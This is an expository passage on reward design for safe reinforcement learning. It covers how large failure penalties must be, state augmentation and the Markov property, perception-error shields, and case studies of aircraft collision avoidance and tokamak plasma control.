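Several researchers have worked out how large a penalty must be to make the optimal policy safe. The problem is easiest when each action has only one possible outcome. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares the best that an unsafe action could earn with the worst that a safe one could. It assumes that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, and that after a safe action the controller can avoid failure for ever. A failed system receives −C at every later step. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the unsafe action is worth at most

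[ r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H ] / (1 − γ)

and the safe one at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a failure 10 steps away requires a penalty of about 1.9, and one 50 steps away requires 193. The penalty must grow with the delay because discounting weakens its influence on the action that caused the failure.

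*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for a single penalty at the moment of failure. If there is an upper limit on how long failure can take once it is inevitable, some finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe, meaning that it never fails from a state where failure can be avoided. These controllers also earn as much reward as any safe controller can.

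Raising the penalty further does no harm in this setting, because a controller that never fails never incurs it. A higher penalty can do harm if every policy carries some risk. If the long route had a one-in-a-billion chance of a scrape, a penalty of 20 billion would lower that route's expected total to −10, and the vehicle would wait at the depot, as it did under strict priority for safety. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when no policy is certain to avoid failure. They also show that a penalty cannot reliably produce the best policy when the designer allows a non-zero risk, for the same reason that a weight of 600 could not select the half-and-half mixture of routes.

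A satellite simulation with a discount factor of 0.6 shows how the other rewards affect the penalty needed. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range.

| Step rewards | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target position with zero speed, otherwise 0 | Any above 0 |
| 1 near the target position at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

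Under the second set of rewards, a satellite can earn rewards while passing the target too fast to recover. Under the third, staying in orbit can accumulate such large negative rewards that failing soon gives a better total. In both cases, the penalty for failure must be far larger than any step reward. Massiani and colleagues advise applying the penalty at the earliest sign of an inevitable failure, so that discounting weakens it less.

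When the system also has to reach a target, the designer must balance the penalty against a reward for arriving and a cost for the effort. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive limits for all these weights. Let A be the reward for arriving, C the penalty for breaking a safety constraint, w the weight on the control cost, and τ the largest total control cost of a policy that meets all the constraints. The optimal policy solves the original constrained problem if

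C > A and w × τ < A

and if the designer gives no extra reward for getting closer to the target. The second condition ensures that a safe arrival always earns more than 0. The first ensures that arriving while breaking a constraint earns less than 0.

The designer usually does not know τ, so Ni and colleagues find it in stages. They first train a controller without safety constraints to reach the target as fast as possible. They use its shortest arrival time to set the penalty for a second controller, which has to be fast and meet the constraints. They then run that controller to estimate τ, which they use to set the weights for the final problem. Each stage starts from the policy learned in the previous one, which makes learning easier. In simulations with several agents, the resulting controllers met the constraints more often than controllers with the original or randomly chosen weights.

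The proof assumes a system without noise. For the vehicle, A is 20, w is 1 and τ is 10, so any penalty above 20 meets the conditions. A penalty just above 20 would be ample if every short trip ended in a scrape (p = 1), because 6/p would be only 6. At p = 0.01, 6/p is 600, so the same penalty is far too small.

### Penalties for random accidents

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, derive a penalty that can allow for chance. Like the aircraft controller of 2020, theirs switches between an untrusted controller and a backup. For a model with n states, no chance and rewards between 0 and r_max, they set

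C = r_max / [ γⁿ × (1 − γ) ]

If transitions are deterministic, a policy that depends only on the current state either fails within n steps or starts repeating itself and never fails. If it fails, the discounted penalty is at least γⁿ times the original penalty, which is still at least r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any run could earn. A policy that fails therefore has a negative score. If the best score is 0 or more, the optimal policy is safe and earns at least as much as any other safe policy. If the best score is negative, no safe policy exists.

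When outcomes are random, the designer divides this penalty by the lowest probability of any path of n steps. Suppose the vehicle's rewards are shifted up by 1, so that the largest is 20, and a scrape is a separate, fifteenth state. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives a penalty of 971 when outcomes are certain, and about 97,000 when the lowest path probability is 0.01. The original vehicle needs a penalty of only about 1,100 at that discount factor. If the designer doesn't know the path probabilities, Miller and colleagues suggest dividing by the smallest probability of any single transition raised to the power n, which is a lower bound on them. This would give the vehicle a penalty of about 10³³.

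Their own controllers have far too many states for the formula, so they replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a training run. With 400 steps, γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 for each step under the untrusted controller, the penalty is about 1,500. They tested the trained controllers in 100 random variations of each scenario and compared them with a common method that predicts which states the system could reach. The table shows how often each method used the untrusted controller, which it was meant to do as much as possible.

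| Scenario | Learned controller | Prediction of reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle steering in a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method had a safety violation in 100 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The lack of violations was also not due to the penalty alone, because Miller and colleagues evaluated the controllers after each round of training, discarded the unsafe ones and kept the best performer among the rest.

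The method works for requirements to avoid something, but not for requirements to reach something. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* that a requirement to reach a target may leave no optimal policy, because a controller can keep earning more reward by delaying its visit.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works even if some risk is unavoidable. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of failure from every state. Their penalty depends on two properties of the MDP. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and policies. Controllability, written κ here, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, the designer finds the state where their probabilities of ending safely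 differ most, and κ is the smallest of these differences. Unless the result is smaller than the worst ordinary step penalty, the Minmax penalty is

C = (r_max − r_min) × D / κ

The theorem covers undiscounted tasks in which every failure ends the run. If the penalty exceeds this value, the optimal policy is safe whatever the other rewards are.

Suppose a scrape ended the vehicle's trip. Rewards run from −1 to 19, D is 10, and κ is 0.01, the difference in scrape probability between the two routes. The Minmax penalty is 20,000, although a penalty of about 583 would be enough for this vehicle. Like 6/p, the Minmax penalty grows as the scrape probability falls, but it is much larger because it has to work for any rewards in the same range. With a second risk-free route, two policies would be equally safe, so κ would be 0 and the formula would be undefined.

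The theorem also states that any penalty below this value makes the optimal policy unsafe. The vehicle example contradicts this, since a lower penalty of 1,000 is enough to make the vehicle take the long route.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states, in which the controller starts next to an unsafe state and two moves from its goal. Each move has a reward of -1. Without randomness, a penalty of 1 is too small because failing loses less reward than making the two moves, so the penalty has to exceed 2. Randomness lowers controllability and raises the Minmax penalty. In their calculations, penalties just above the Minmax value gave the highest success rate at every level of randomness tested. Penalties based only on the diameter sometimes produced unsafe policies. Those based only on controllability were sometimes large enough despite being smaller than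 the Minmax penalty, which is further evidence against the second part of the theorem.

Computing D and κ exactly means examining every policy, so their learning algorithm instead tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In a simulated robot task from 2023, where hitting an obstacle ended the run, this algorithm had far fewer failures than three others, two of which used constraints, but it also earned lower rewards. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) develops this way of estimating the penalty into a method that works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

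The shortcut leaves out the division by κ. With accurate estimates, it would set a penalty of only about 20, so the vehicle would take the short route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to rise as accidents lower the estimated values, and in a grid with lava it did rise with the amount of randomness. But a 1 per cent risk barely lowers the values. The researchers also treat every failure as equally bad, although they note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby.

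### Ordering the rewards for hazards and goals

A designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities can still avoid some bad choices. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, divide the states into obstacles, goals and everything else, which they call the background. Obstacles and goals end the run, and rewards depend only on the type of state. Their rule is

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

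The middle term is the discounted total reward for wandering in the background forever. Reaching the goal must be better than that, and hitting an obstacle must be worse.

They prove that the optimal policy under this rule is Pareto-optimal. Any other policy that is more likely to have reached a goal, or less likely to have hit an obstacle, after some number of steps must do worse on one of these two measures after the same or a different number of steps. They tested three sets of rewards in a small grid containing lava, using γ = 0.9.

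| Lava | Background | Goal | Background for ever | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1 | +1 | −1 | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | Worse than another policy |

All three sets rank lava below the background and the background below the goal. In the last set, however, the penalty for entering the lava is much smaller than the penalty for wandering for a long time, so the rewards do little to keep the controller out of the lava. Of 1,000 random reward sets with the same ranking, 90.5 per cent led to a policy that another policy beat. The first set narrowly fails the rule but still works, so the rule is sufficient but not necessary.

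The rule excludes senseless behaviour, but the designer still has to decide how to weigh speed against scrapes. If a scrape ends the trip and γ is 0.9, any scrape penalty above 10 satisfies the rule. The vehicle may then take the short route, which is Pareto-optimal because it delivers sooner. The long route is also Pareto-optimal, because it avoids scrapes.

### Why a sufficient penalty can still fail in training

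A very large penalty may make the right policy optimal but still prevent a program from finding it. One reason is that a learner estimates the value of the short route from sample trips, and a rare, large penalty makes the trips' totals vary widely. The table shows how many trips the learner needs to estimate the mean total with a standard error of 1 when the penalty is 6/p, the smallest that suffices.

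| Scrape probability | Penalty | Standard deviation of a trip's total | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 60 | about 3,600 |
| 0.001 | 6,000 | 190 | about 36,000 |
| 0.0001 | 60,000 | 600 | about 360,000 |

Using a larger penalty for safety's sake makes this worse, since doubling the penalty quadruples the number of trips.

Large penalties can also discourage exploration. Early in training, a controller fails often, and if each failure brings a very large penalty, it may learn to avoid the whole area around a hazard, including the best safe path. In the lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, larger penalties lengthened training, while small ones led to unsafe policies.

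Large penalties also make numerical accuracy a problem, because a neural network that estimates values has to represent both the penalty and the small differences between safe actions. With a penalty of 60,000, an error of one part in 10,000 is 6, as large as the difference between the two routes on a trip without a scrape. Single-precision numbers hold about seven significant digits, so adding a step reward of 1 to a total above about 17 million has no effect. With a penalty of 10³³, every other reward would be lost to rounding. Miller and colleagues note that an explicit formula helps the designer choose a suitable number format before training. Tiered rewards can cause the same problem when there are many tiers, because each tier must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as bad as the next. With six tiers and γ = 0.99, the lowest reward is more than 100 million times as large in magnitude as the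 fifth.

Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest sufficient penalty, even though larger ones are harmless in theory. They warn that their proof does not apply when a neural network approximates the values, because an error in the value of a state where failure is unavoidable can affect the values of safe states. Even so, they cite a benchmark in which penalties worked better than a leading constrained algorithm. Other researchers start training with loose safety constraints and tighten them gradually. Ni and colleagues say this reduces the instability but does not determine how large the final penalty must be.

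## What the state representation lets the reward see

The step reward r(s, a, s′) depends on a state, an action and the next state, so two situations that look the same in the model earn the same reward. To penalise late deliveries, for example, the designer needs a state that includes the time. The designer therefore has to choose the state representation and the combined reward function together.

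### The Markov property and a wet floor

Let H_t be everything that has happened up to step t, including all earlier states, actions and rewards. A state representation has the Markov property if, for every action a,

P(next state, reward | H_t, a) = P(next state, reward | s_t, a)

In a Markov decision process, the history adds nothing to the prediction once the current state is known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the counterexample of a robot whose state is its current camera image. The robot may be moving at different speeds when it captures two identical images, so the same action can lead to different results. Adding recent images or an estimate of the speed to the state can solve this.

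Suppose the floor beside the machine is wet on half of all days. The probability of a scrape on the short route is 0.019 when the floor is wet and 0.001 when it is dry, for an average of 0.01. The table gives the expected totals at C = 500.

| Floor | Scrape probability | Expected scrape cost | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the state | 0.01 | 5 | 11 | 10 | Short |
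| Dry | 0.001 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 10 | Short |
| Wet | 0.019 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 10 | Long |

If the state contains only the vehicle's position, the vehicle always takes the short route. If the state also records whether the floor is wet, the vehicle takes the long route on wet days, because the expected scrape penalty of 9.5 exceeds the 6 it gains by taking the short route. The mean total reward per trip rises from 11 to 12.75, and the scrape probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, even though the rewards and the combined reward function are the same.

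The vehicle now uses each route for half its trips, as it did under the random mixture that best met the limit of 0.005. Both policies have an expected delivery total of 13, but the new one causes a tenth as many scrapes because it takes the short route only when the floor is dry. The optimal policy is also less sensitive to the penalty C. It stays the same for any C between about 316 and 6,000, whereas it switches at C = 600 when the state leaves out the floor's condition.

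Leaving the floor's condition out of the state breaks the Markov property because the floor stays wet or dry all day. After a scrape, the probability that the floor is wet rises from 50 to 95 per cent, so the probability of a scrape on the next short trip that day is about 0.018 instead of 0.01. The vehicle's history therefore helps to predict the next scrape, but a state containing only the position does not record that history. History is still a poor substitute for a floor sensor, because one short trip without a scrape lowers the probability of a wet floor only from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

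If the floor changed at random before every trip, earlier trips would not help predict the next one. The state with only the position would then have the Markov property, and its scrape probability of 0.01 would be correct, but the vehicle would still lose 1.75 per trip by ignoring the floor. The Markov property guarantees only that the state includes everything useful from the recorded history, which may omit a useful variable such as the floor's condition. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) proves that leaving out even one necessary variable can lower the best attainable value. The proof uses a hidden variable with two values that call for different actions, as the wet and dry floors do.

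### Adding memory to the state

When a reward depends on the past, the designer can add the relevant part of the past to the state, which is known as state augmentation. The designer chooses what to record, sets its starting value, and specifies how each step updates it. The reward can then depend on this record as well as the position. The table shows four examples for the delivery vehicle, whose original model has 14 states.

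| Rule | Memory | Update | States, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver within 12 steps of the order | Elapsed steps | Add 1, up to "late" | 196 |
| Charge more for a third scrape | Number of scrapes | Add 1 after a scrape, up to 3 | 56 |
| Score the worst step of the trip | Lowest reward so far | Keep the lower of the old value and the new reward | 42 |
| Get clearance before passing the machine | Not cleared, cleared or rule broken | Change when the vehicle gets clearance or passes the machine | 42 |

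For the deadline, suppose C is 1,000, loading sometimes delays departure, and a late delivery earns nothing. If the vehicle leaves within 2 steps of the order, both routes are on time and it takes the long one. If it leaves after 3 to 8 steps, only the short route is on time, and it scores 6 while the long route scores −10. After more than 8 steps, both routes are late, and the long route is better because it scores −10 while the short route scores −14. The vehicle is at the depot in all three cases, so a state without the elapsed time cannot distinguish them.

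A counter works the same way for cumulative exposure. Suppose the vehicle's bodywork can withstand two scrapes, but a third destroys it, with a penalty of 10,000. Once the counter reaches 2, the short route has an expected scrape penalty of 100, so the vehicle takes the long one. Without the counter, the reward function must give every scrape the same penalty.

The worst-step rule also needs a change to the rewards. The first step keeps its original reward, and each later step gets only the change it makes to the running minimum. On a short trip with a scrape at C = 500, the original rewards are −1, −501, −1 and 19. The new rewards are −1, −500, 0 and 0, which add up to the minimum, −501. An ordinary program that maximises expected totals can therefore maximise the expected minimum. The change also gives the right answer for a route past two machines, because a second scrape adds no further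 penalty once the state has recorded the first.

Rules about the order of events need an automaton, which is a short list of conditions with instructions for moving between them. In the clearance example, the vehicle starts each trip as "not cleared". Getting clearance changes this to "cleared", but passing the machine first changes it to "rule broken" and brings a penalty. Later clearance makes no difference. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) presents an algorithm that turns a process with such history-dependent rewards into an equivalent MDP.

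### A general conversion and its tests

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, extend the worst-step method to any function f of the rewards in a run. Each step earns the change that it causes in f:

new reward at step t = f(r₁, …, r_t) − f(r₁, …, r_{t−1})

Over a run, these changes add up to the final value of f. The state needs enough memory to calculate each change. For the minimum, the mean and the Sharpe ratio, this means storing the same few values that Tang and colleagues use. The researchers prove that every policy has the same expected score in the converted problem as in the original. The conversion always exists because the state could store the whole list of rewards, but that list grows with every step. The researchers also identify a large class of functions for which a fixed amount of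 memory is enough.

The simplest test shows why the memory is necessary. A controller first receives 1 or −1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The score is the lower of the two rewards. After a 1, the gamble is better. After a −1, the certain 0 is better, because the gamble can only lower the minimum. Solving the converted problem gives this policy, with an expected score of −0.15. An earlier method without the memory always takes the certain 0 and scores −0.5.

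In a lunar lander simulation with random wind, the researchers trained one controller with a penalty on its highest speed during the descent and another with a penalty on its squared speed at every step. The first consistently achieved a better trade-off between speed and the other landing rewards. The conversion also worked well for finding the best state reached during a run. In simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, training with the usual sum of rewards took about twice as many steps to reach the best performance. But on runs of many hundreds of steps, learning with the conversion was slow at first, possibly because the controller received no reward until it improved on its starting point.

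The results for share portfolios are less encouraging. Using the exact Sharpe ratio instead of an approximation raised the average ratio from 10.51 to 13.33 in the training years. In the test years the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, and the difference was not significant. The conversion gives the program the right objective, but the policy can still overfit its training data.

The designer can use existing software without new settings, but has to be careful with the discount factor γ, because the changes add up to f only if they all count equally. With γ = 0.9, the short trip with a scrape would score −1 − 0.9 × 500 = −451 instead of −501.

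### Meeting a deadline or hurrying

In *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) apply state augmentation to computer-controlled physical systems that must reach a target by a fixed time. They argue that many reward functions for such tasks encourage the controller to arrive as soon as possible rather than just by the deadline. The fastest policy meets the deadline if any policy can, but a reward for speed treats slower policies as worse even when they also meet it.

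Rewarding only an on-time arrival would avoid this, but a learning program would then get no guidance until it happened to reach the target. Liu and colleagues therefore give a penalty at each step before arrival that depends on the distance to the target. After arrival, the controller gets these penalties back over the remaining steps. Every on-time run earns a total of 10 and every late run −10, so if P is the probability of arriving on time,

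expected total = 10P − 10(1 − P) = 20P − 10

Maximising the expected total is then the same as maximising P. Collisions also count as failures. Under this rule, a delivery vehicle with time for either route would take the longer one, because arriving early adds no reward.

The refund depends on the remaining time, the earlier penalties, and whether the controller has reached the target, so Liu and colleagues add all three to the state. They store the earlier rewards in a list whose length equals the deadline, but the refund formula uses only their sum, so a single running total would be enough.

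The experiments compared the proposed method with two rewards, one based on a logical formula for the task and the other on distance alone. The first task was to turn a motor to a set angle, and the second was to control the orientation of a rigid body such as a satellite. The table gives the share of test runs that reached the target on time without a collision.

| Task and deadline | Deadline method | Logic-based reward | Distance-based reward |
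|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 15 steps | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| Motor, 20 steps | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| Motor, 30 steps | 100% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| Orientation, 15 steps | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| Orientation, 20 steps | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| Orientation, 30 steps | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

The advantage over the logic-based reward is smallest at the longest deadline, when a controller that hurries usually arrives on time. The method changes both the reward and the state, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues also prove that a policy whose expected total is within 1 of the best has an on-time probability within 5 percentage points of the best. This does not guarantee any particular success rate, because even the best policy may miss the deadline often.

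### The cost of a larger state

Each new variable multiplies the number of states, so six variables with ten values each give a million combinations. Tracking running totals takes an especially large amount of computation. The algorithm of Peng and colleagues, for example, runs in pseudopolynomial time, which means its running time grows with the numerical size of the rewards, not just with the number of digits needed to write them.

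A larger state also leaves less data for estimating each probability. Suppose the designer has records of 500 short trips, half of them on a wet floor. At C = 500, the vehicle takes the long route only if the estimated scrape probability on a wet floor exceeds 0.012, which requires at least 4 scrapes in 250 trips. There is a 30 per cent chance that the records contain 3 or fewer, in which case the designer gains nothing from having added the right variable.

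Designers can limit the number of states by merging similar ones, for example by dividing a continuous moisture reading into "wet" and "dry". *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the condition, called lumpability, under which merging states preserves the Markov property. Two states can share a group only if they have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other groups. For a controller, this must hold for every action, and the rewards must match too. Wet and dry floors can't share a group because their scrape probabilities differ.

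If the designer merges such states anyway, the model has to use a weighted average of their probabilities and rewards. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the weights are a free choice, so the same merger can produce many different models. If the designer collects data in summer, when the floor is wet on one day in ten, the average scrape probability is 0.0028. In a winter with four wet days in five, the average is 0.0154. At C = 500, even a vehicle that ignores whether the floor is wet should switch to the long route that winter, but the summer model would keep it on the short one.

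Knowing in advance which variables matter would help. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies the variables that cause a chosen property, such as reaching a failure state, and simplifies the rest of the model. The method currently has to analyse the whole MDP first, so it cannot help with a model too large to analyse.

### Sensors that report the wrong state

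Even if the state includes the right variables, the controller may get wrong values for them. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that sensor noise can make the observations depend on the past even when the underlying system has the Markov property. Earlier readings then carry extra information because they help reveal which readings are wrong.

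Suppose the vehicle's floor sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time. When it reads "dry", the scrape probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.019 = 0.0028, almost three times the probability on a dry floor. At C = 500 the vehicle should still take the short route after a "dry" reading and the long route after a "wet" one, so the error does not change the best policy. But a shield that limits the scrape probability to 0.002 and treats the sensor reading as correct would allow the short route after a "dry" reading, and the vehicle would exceed the limit.

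Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address this problem with conformal prediction. Instead of one estimate of the state, the perception system gives a set of possible states. The designer uses examples with known states to calibrate how large the sets must be, so that

P(the true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The shield then allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. If the vehicle's sensor gives the set {dry, wet}, the shield blocks the short route because it is too dangerous on a wet floor. If the long route is closed, the vehicle has no allowed action and is stuck.

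The guarantee covers the set of states, not the safety of the vehicle, and it is an average over all readings. With equal numbers of wet and dry days, 95 per cent coverage could mean 100 per cent on dry floors and 90 per cent on wet ones, where errors are more dangerous. Scarbro and colleagues would like to guarantee that each permitted action is safe with high probability, but they leave this to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration data must resemble what the controller encounters in use, but the shield changes which states the controller visits.

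A proven safety bound applies when perception is perfect. If the shield allows only actions whose risk of failure over a fixed number of future steps is at most λ, and the controller starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96 per cent, which is too weak to be useful.

The researchers tested the shield on a simulated robot representing an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network used camera images to classify the robot's position and heading as one of 15 combinations. The researchers measured the network's errors, built them into a probabilistic model, and calculated the results for up to 30 steps. They compared the conformal shield with an ordinary shield that used only the network's single best estimate.

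The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot was also more likely to complete its run than with the ordinary shield. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, failures fell further, but the larger sets often left no permitted action, and the robot completed fewer runs. Some of the reduction in failures came from runs that ended early because the robot was stuck. A real aircraft would need a fallback when no action is permitted, such as taking another reading, stopping or calling an operator. The model also treats perception errors as independent given the true state, so it leaves out persistent errors such as those from a dirty lens.

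*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids the calibration problem by estimating the error rates separately for each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the controller visits each state. The shield combines a confidence interval for each rate with the controller's past actions and readings to calculate a range of probabilities for each state. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is safe reaches a chosen threshold throughout these ranges.

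For the vehicle, suppose the designer tests the floor sensor 100 times on each type of floor and finds 10 errors on each. The best estimate is that a "dry" reading is right 90 per cent of the time. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for each error rate runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent, so the probability of a dry floor could be as low as 82 per cent. If the shield requires a probability of at least 85 per cent, it blocks the short route. With 1,000 tests on each type of floor and the same share of errors, the lowest probability would be about 88 per cent, and the shield would allow the short route.

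The method has a safety guarantee over a limited number of steps, provided the true error rates lie within the intervals. In four simulated tasks, the new shield and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster sampling-based version has no guarantee. New conditions can also move the error rates outside the intervals. For example, if a new cleaning product makes the sensor register wet floors as dry, the designer has to test the sensor again.

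## How the system's purpose decides the choice

With C = 1,000, the delivery vehicle takes the long route if it maximises the total reward of a trip, and the short route if it maximises the average reward per step over repeated trips. Which rule to use depends on what the operator needs the vehicle for. If the vehicle waits at the depot for the next order after each delivery, arriving six steps earlier saves only the 6 points already counted in the total, so the long route is better. If orders are always waiting, the vehicle can use the saved time for more deliveries, so the short route is better.

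### From questions to a rule

Six questions of this kind settle most of the choice.

| Question about the purpose | Answer | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task end? | Yes, when the work is done | Total reward | The total is finite and every step counts in full |
| | Yes, on a fixed date | Finite-horizon total, with the time left in the state | The best action changes as time runs out |
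| | It may stop by chance at any step | Discounted sum | γ is the probability of continuing |
| | No | Long-run average | A total may be infinite, and saved time has a use |
| Does harm accumulate? | Yes | Sum of penalties | Two scrapes cost twice as much as one |
| | No, one bad moment decides | Minimum, or reach-avoid | Good steps cannot hide the worst one |
| Can a later gain compensate for the harm? | Yes | Weighted sum | The weight is the price of the harm |
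| | No | Limit on the probability of failure, or strict priority | Performance cannot buy risk beyond the limit |
| Must several objectives be good at once? | Yes | Product, or a soft minimum | One bad score pulls down the whole |
| Is there one mission or a large fleet? | A fleet with independent accidents | Mean | Good and bad runs average out |
| | One mission, or accidents with a shared cause | CVaR, or a limit on the probability of failure | The mean may be far from what happens |
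| Is there a deadline? | Yes | Probability of finishing on time, with elapsed time in the state | Arriving early is worth nothing extra |

It helps to ask about compensation first, because if the answer is no, that harm does not belong in the sum. The operator then needs a limit on the harm, and the remaining questions apply only to the deliveries.

Some requirements conflict. If a vehicle must operate indefinitely and never hit anyone, but every route carries a small risk, no policy is acceptable because an accident will eventually happen. The designer then has to limit the risk over a fixed period, such as a year.

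The table is a starting point and cannot prove that a rule is right. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a combined reward function matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none. For a car, those people include passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents and regulators, who may answer the questions differently.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large commercial aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand over many years, and some of its rules have lost their original justification. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014) reports that TCAS works as intended but also alerts during many normal, safe operations. Its successor, ACAS X, uses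 logic computed from an MDP by dynamic programming.

The system's purpose is to prevent collisions without unnecessary alerts. No number of quiet flights makes up for a collision, so the table suggests a limit on collision risk. The developers instead minimised a cost function that covers both collisions and alerts. One reason to accept this is that unnecessary alerts are themselves a safety problem. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS alerts so frequently during some approaches to parallel runways that pilots often switch off its instructions. Penalising alerts therefore helps keep pilots willing to follow the necessary ones.

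If the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, the logic should alert only if doing so lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.01. In an encounter where an alert would lower it from 0.03 to 0.005, the reduction is 0.025, so the logic should alert. If an alert would lower it from 0.006 to 0.001, the reduction is only 0.005, so the logic should not alert yet. Halving the alert penalty to 0.005 would put this second encounter exactly at the threshold.

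The mean suits a system that handles encounters across a worldwide fleet. However, aircraft with the same logic share its modelling errors, so those errors do not average out.

The state covers the relative position and velocity of the aircraft. A separate cost for reversing an instruction would also require the state to include the instruction currently displayed. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that the sensors are noisy and that pilots and aircraft respond in different ways. Earlier work on the logic assumed that pilots always respond to alerts as instructed. A program that counts on a prompt response may wait until it is too late to alert a slow pilot. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that departures from the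 assumed response can reduce safety, and they extend the method to uncertain responses.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, by Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, describes how the developers tuned the costs in stages. They first optimised the system for more safety and fewer alerts, then adjusted it to be suitable and acceptable in operation. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* adds that system experts and operational users define these objectives. For each new set of costs, the developers must solve the model again and simulate many encounters. Smith's surrogate modelling reduces this work by fitting an approximation that is quick to compute to the results of earlier trials and using it to look for better settings.

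ACAS X now has separate versions for airliners, large drones, small drones and helicopters. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes billions of hours of simulated flight and claims better safety and dramatically fewer nuisance alerts. The page is a summary for the public, so it is weaker evidence than a published comparison of collision and alert rates would be.

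### A plasma with many targets at once

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma with magnetic fields, mainly for nuclear fusion research. The controller has to keep the plasma's current, position and shape on target at the same time, because getting the current right is of little use if the plasma touches the wall.

Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained such a controller in simulation and then ran it on a tokamak in Lausanne. It reads magnetic measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. At each step, the reward function converts the error on each objective into a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores nonlinearly, for example with a smooth version of the minimum:

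step reward = Σ wᵢ xᵢ exp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(αxᵢ)

where xᵢ is the score on objective i, wᵢ its weight, and α a negative number. At α = 0 this is the weighted mean, and as α falls it approaches the minimum. Suppose two objectives have equal weights. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5, but with α = −5 the first pair earns 0.11 and the second 0.5. The controller therefore gains most by improving whichever objective is doing worst.

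The rewards still add up over time, with discounting. The nonlinear part uses only the current step's scores, so the state doesn't have to include past rewards. The method of Peng and colleagues does require that record, because it applies a nonlinear function to the totals of a whole run. The drawback of using only current scores is that the controller can still accept a bad step in exchange for a good one later.

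In one experiment on the real machine, the typical error was 0.78 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.59 per cent in its current. The researchers also produced several unusual shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. To change the target shape, they changed the reward and trained again instead of designing a new controller by hand.

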